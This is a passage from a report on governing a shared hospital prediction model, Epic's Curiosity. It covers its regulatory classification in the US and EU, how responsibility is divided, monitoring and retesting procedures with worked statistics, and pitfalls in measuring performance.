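| | Planning beds | Advising on discharge |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | Not a device | A device unless it meets all four criteria, and the fourth is doubtful |
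| EU device law | Not a device, because the purpose is administrative | Probably a device, class IIa or higher |
| EU AI Act | Probably not high-risk | High-risk if it is such a device, with duties from August 2028 |

The American entry for bed planning fits Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026). According to that article, classification depends on intended use rather than technology, and the FDA's guidance doesn't cover scheduling software that involves no clinical decision. Both columns have the same model, patients and number.

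A planning tool can easily become a discharge tool. On a busy night, the bed manager might look up which patients have the lowest risk and ask their doctors to discharge them. The hospital can make this less likely by showing the bed manager only totals. In the EU, a hospital that turns a planning tool into a discharge tool on its own initiative may take on the legal duties of a provider. In the US, the hospital would be using the tool in a way the vendor may never have tested.

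### Who is responsible for what

| Party | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Developer | Test each claimed use, publish failures, state which uses are out of scope, and give notice of updates |
| Record-system vendor | Send the right data to the model, display the result with its limits, and keep logs |
| Hospital | Choose the uses, test them on local patients, train staff, and stop uses that fail |
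| Clinician | Use the estimate only for its approved purpose, weigh it against other evidence, and report errors |

A clinician can reasonably be expected to notice that an estimate doesn't account for a recent bereavement, but not that the model overstates everyone's risk by half. Finding that error requires comparing thousands of estimates with outcomes, so the hospital and developer should be responsible for it. In practice, a patient harmed by such an error may struggle to establish who is liable. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan describe the rules on liability and monitoring as immature, especially for models that vendors update without telling users.

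Epic is both the developer of Curiosity and the record-system vendor, so the hospital has no separate vendor to check the developer's claims. The division between hospital and developer is also becoming less clear. Fierce Healthcare reports that Epic's Agent Factory lets hospitals adapt its AI tools or build new ones without writing code, and share them with others. A hospital that shares a discharge tool with 30 others takes on some of a developer's responsibilities, even if it lacks the staff to meet them.

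The contract should cover what the law does not. It could require the vendor to provide the old model-card information, results for each patient group and 60 days' notice of any update. It could also let the hospital keep the previous version if the new one fails a local test.

### A fault that reaches many hospitals at once

Epic has 43.7% of the US market for record systems in acute-care hospitals and says its software is installed in more than 3,700 hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare. A single faulty update to Curiosity could eventually reach that many hospitals, though these figures don't show how many use it now.

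Suppose each model has a 1% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If 100 hospitals each use a different model, an average of one hospital a year will be affected. If they all share one model, that average is the same, but a fault affects all 100 hospitals at once, on average once in a hundred years. A patient who seeks a second opinion at another hospital may then get the same wrong estimate, and no nearby hospital has a different model to compare it with.

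Sharing one model also has advantages. One hospital with 12 patients who have a rare disease can't tell whether the model underestimates their risk, but 100 such hospitals have 1,200 patients between them. A correction can reach every hospital within days. To get these benefits, the hospitals need to pool their results and incident reports. Epic could also release each update to a few hospitals first and wait for their results before sending it to the rest.

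A hospital that is unhappy with the model can't easily leave the vendor, because changing the record system is a huge project. In practice, it can protect itself by keeping an alternative for each important use, such as the readmission score the ward used before.

### A monitoring procedure

A hospital could monitor a general model in six steps:

1. List every use, with its purpose, users, patients, threshold, model version and a named person in charge. Block clinical questions that are not on the list, or label the answers as untested.
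2. Compare predicted risks with outcomes for each use, overall and for important patient groups.
3. Set alarms for changes in the input data, the predictions and the outcomes.
4. Retest every listed use before accepting an update.
5. Give staff a simple way to report errors, and send serious reports to the vendor and to other hospitals.
6. Make it possible to switch off one use or the whole model at any hour, with a rehearsed fallback.

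The input alarms are the fastest because they don't wait for outcomes. If the laboratory changes its code for HbA1c on Monday, the share of patients with an HbA1c result may fall to almost nothing by Tuesday. The model will still produce estimates, so without an alarm the change may go unnoticed. An input alarm shows that the data have changed, but not which predictions have become worse.

A hospital needs data on enough patients to detect reliably when a model's predicted risks no longer match the real ones. Suppose 500 patients a month leave hospital with a 20% predicted risk of readmission. If the predictions are accurate, about 100 should return, with a standard deviation of about 9. The hospital might therefore investigate when 127 or more return, which is three standard deviations above the expected number. If the real risk rises to 25%, one month's data will trigger this alarm only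 about 44% of the time. With two months of data and the same three-standard-deviation rule, the chance is about 82%.

Monitoring many uses also produces many false alarms. If a hospital checks forty uses in ten patient groups every month, it makes 4,800 checks a year. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the hospital will have about 240 false alarms a year to investigate. If it sets the alarm to go off only when a result is more than three standard deviations from the expected value, it will have about 13.

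#### Retesting after an update

The simplest way to retest an updated model is to run the old and new versions on the same past patients and compare their accuracy, calibration and alarms for each use. These patients must come from after the period covered by the new version's training data, because patients used to test one version may be in the training data for the next.

Simulation makes the comparison noisier. With 60 timelines, two runs of the same version on a patient with a 20% risk will typically differ by about 7 percentage points, so many patients near a threshold will be above it in one run and below it in the other, even if Epic has changed nothing. The hospital should first run the old version twice. If 6% of patients switch between those two runs and 7% switch after the update, the update has had little effect on who gets an alarm. If 20% switch after the update, someone should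 look at those patients' records.

#### Reporting errors and switching the model off

An incident report should include the estimate the clinician saw, the model version, the model's input at that moment and what the clinician did next. The hospital has to save the estimate, because rerunning the simulation will give a slightly different answer.

If the software is a medical device, American hospitals must report to the FDA and the manufacturer any death it may have caused, and to the manufacturer any serious injury. Hospitals have no such duty for exempt software, so the contract should also cover this reporting.

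When a hospital switches off the model, it must also stop staff and other systems from acting on the model's earlier outputs. If a faulty update has already produced the next day's call list, nurses will follow that list unless someone withdraws it. The hospital should decide in advance who can withdraw it, including overnight, and what the nurses will use instead.

### Why the measurements can mislead

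Checking a model too early can make outcomes look rarer than they are. Suppose a hospital checks its 30-day readmission model on 30 April, using everyone discharged in April. Patients who left on 1 April have been followed for 29 days, but those who left on 29 April have been followed for only one. If discharges and readmissions are evenly spread, only about half of the readmissions have happened yet, so a true rate of 20% looks like 10%. Recalibrating the model on these figures would roughly halve every predicted risk. The hospital should wait until every patient's 30 days are over, and allow extra time for late entries.

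Long-term predictions are much harder to monitor. A hospital cannot check the calibration of a two-year stroke forecast until two years have passed, and Epic may have replaced the model several times by then. The hospital can test each new version on older records and track earlier outcomes, such as strokes within three months, but neither fully substitutes for the two-year results.

Alerts also change the outcomes, so a model that helps prevent readmissions will appear to overstate the risk, as in the earlier example of nurse visits.

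An alert can also make a useless model look good. Suppose 10% of patients have undiagnosed kidney disease, and a model flags 1,000 of 2,000 patients at random. Doctors test all the flagged patients and find 100 cases, but they test only 30% of the others and find 30. Flagged patients are then more than three times as likely to have kidney disease in their records, and the model's AUROC is 0.64 instead of the 0.5 expected from chance.

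To limit both distortions, the hospital can use the logs and comparison groups described earlier, and test for undiagnosed disease in a random sample of patients who had no alerts. Withholding predictions from a comparison group is acceptable only while nobody knows whether the predictions help.

### Epic's validation suite and local testing

Epic offers its customers an open-source AI Trust and Assurance Suite for testing models locally and then monitoring them, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Its public code includes a package called seismometer, which has ready-made analyses of a model's accuracy, its performance in different patient groups and the effects of interventions. This saves a small hospital from writing its own software, and anyone can inspect how the package calculates its results.

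The suite is easiest to apply to a fixed question, such as readmission within 30 days, for which the hospital has both a score and a recorded outcome. A doctor who asks Curiosity a new question has no past scores and outcomes to check for that question. Because Epic makes both the model and the tool for checking it, a hospital should calculate at least some of the results independently.

Many hospitals have not done even basic local tests. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 65% of hospitals in a 2023 survey used predictive models, and 79% of those got models from their record-system vendor. Among the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. The percentages that tested may have risen since, but "tested" could mean a single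 check before launch, which is much less than the monitoring described above.

Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to test. The hospitals least able to check a model may therefore depend most on the vendor's claims, and they will soon lose the federal disclosures too. A hospital that hasn't yet tested Curiosity on its own patients has a good reason to wait, although Carl Dvorak, president of Epic International, urged customers at Epic's August 2026 meeting to work with regulators but also to "not find another reason to wait", as Fierce Healthcare reports.
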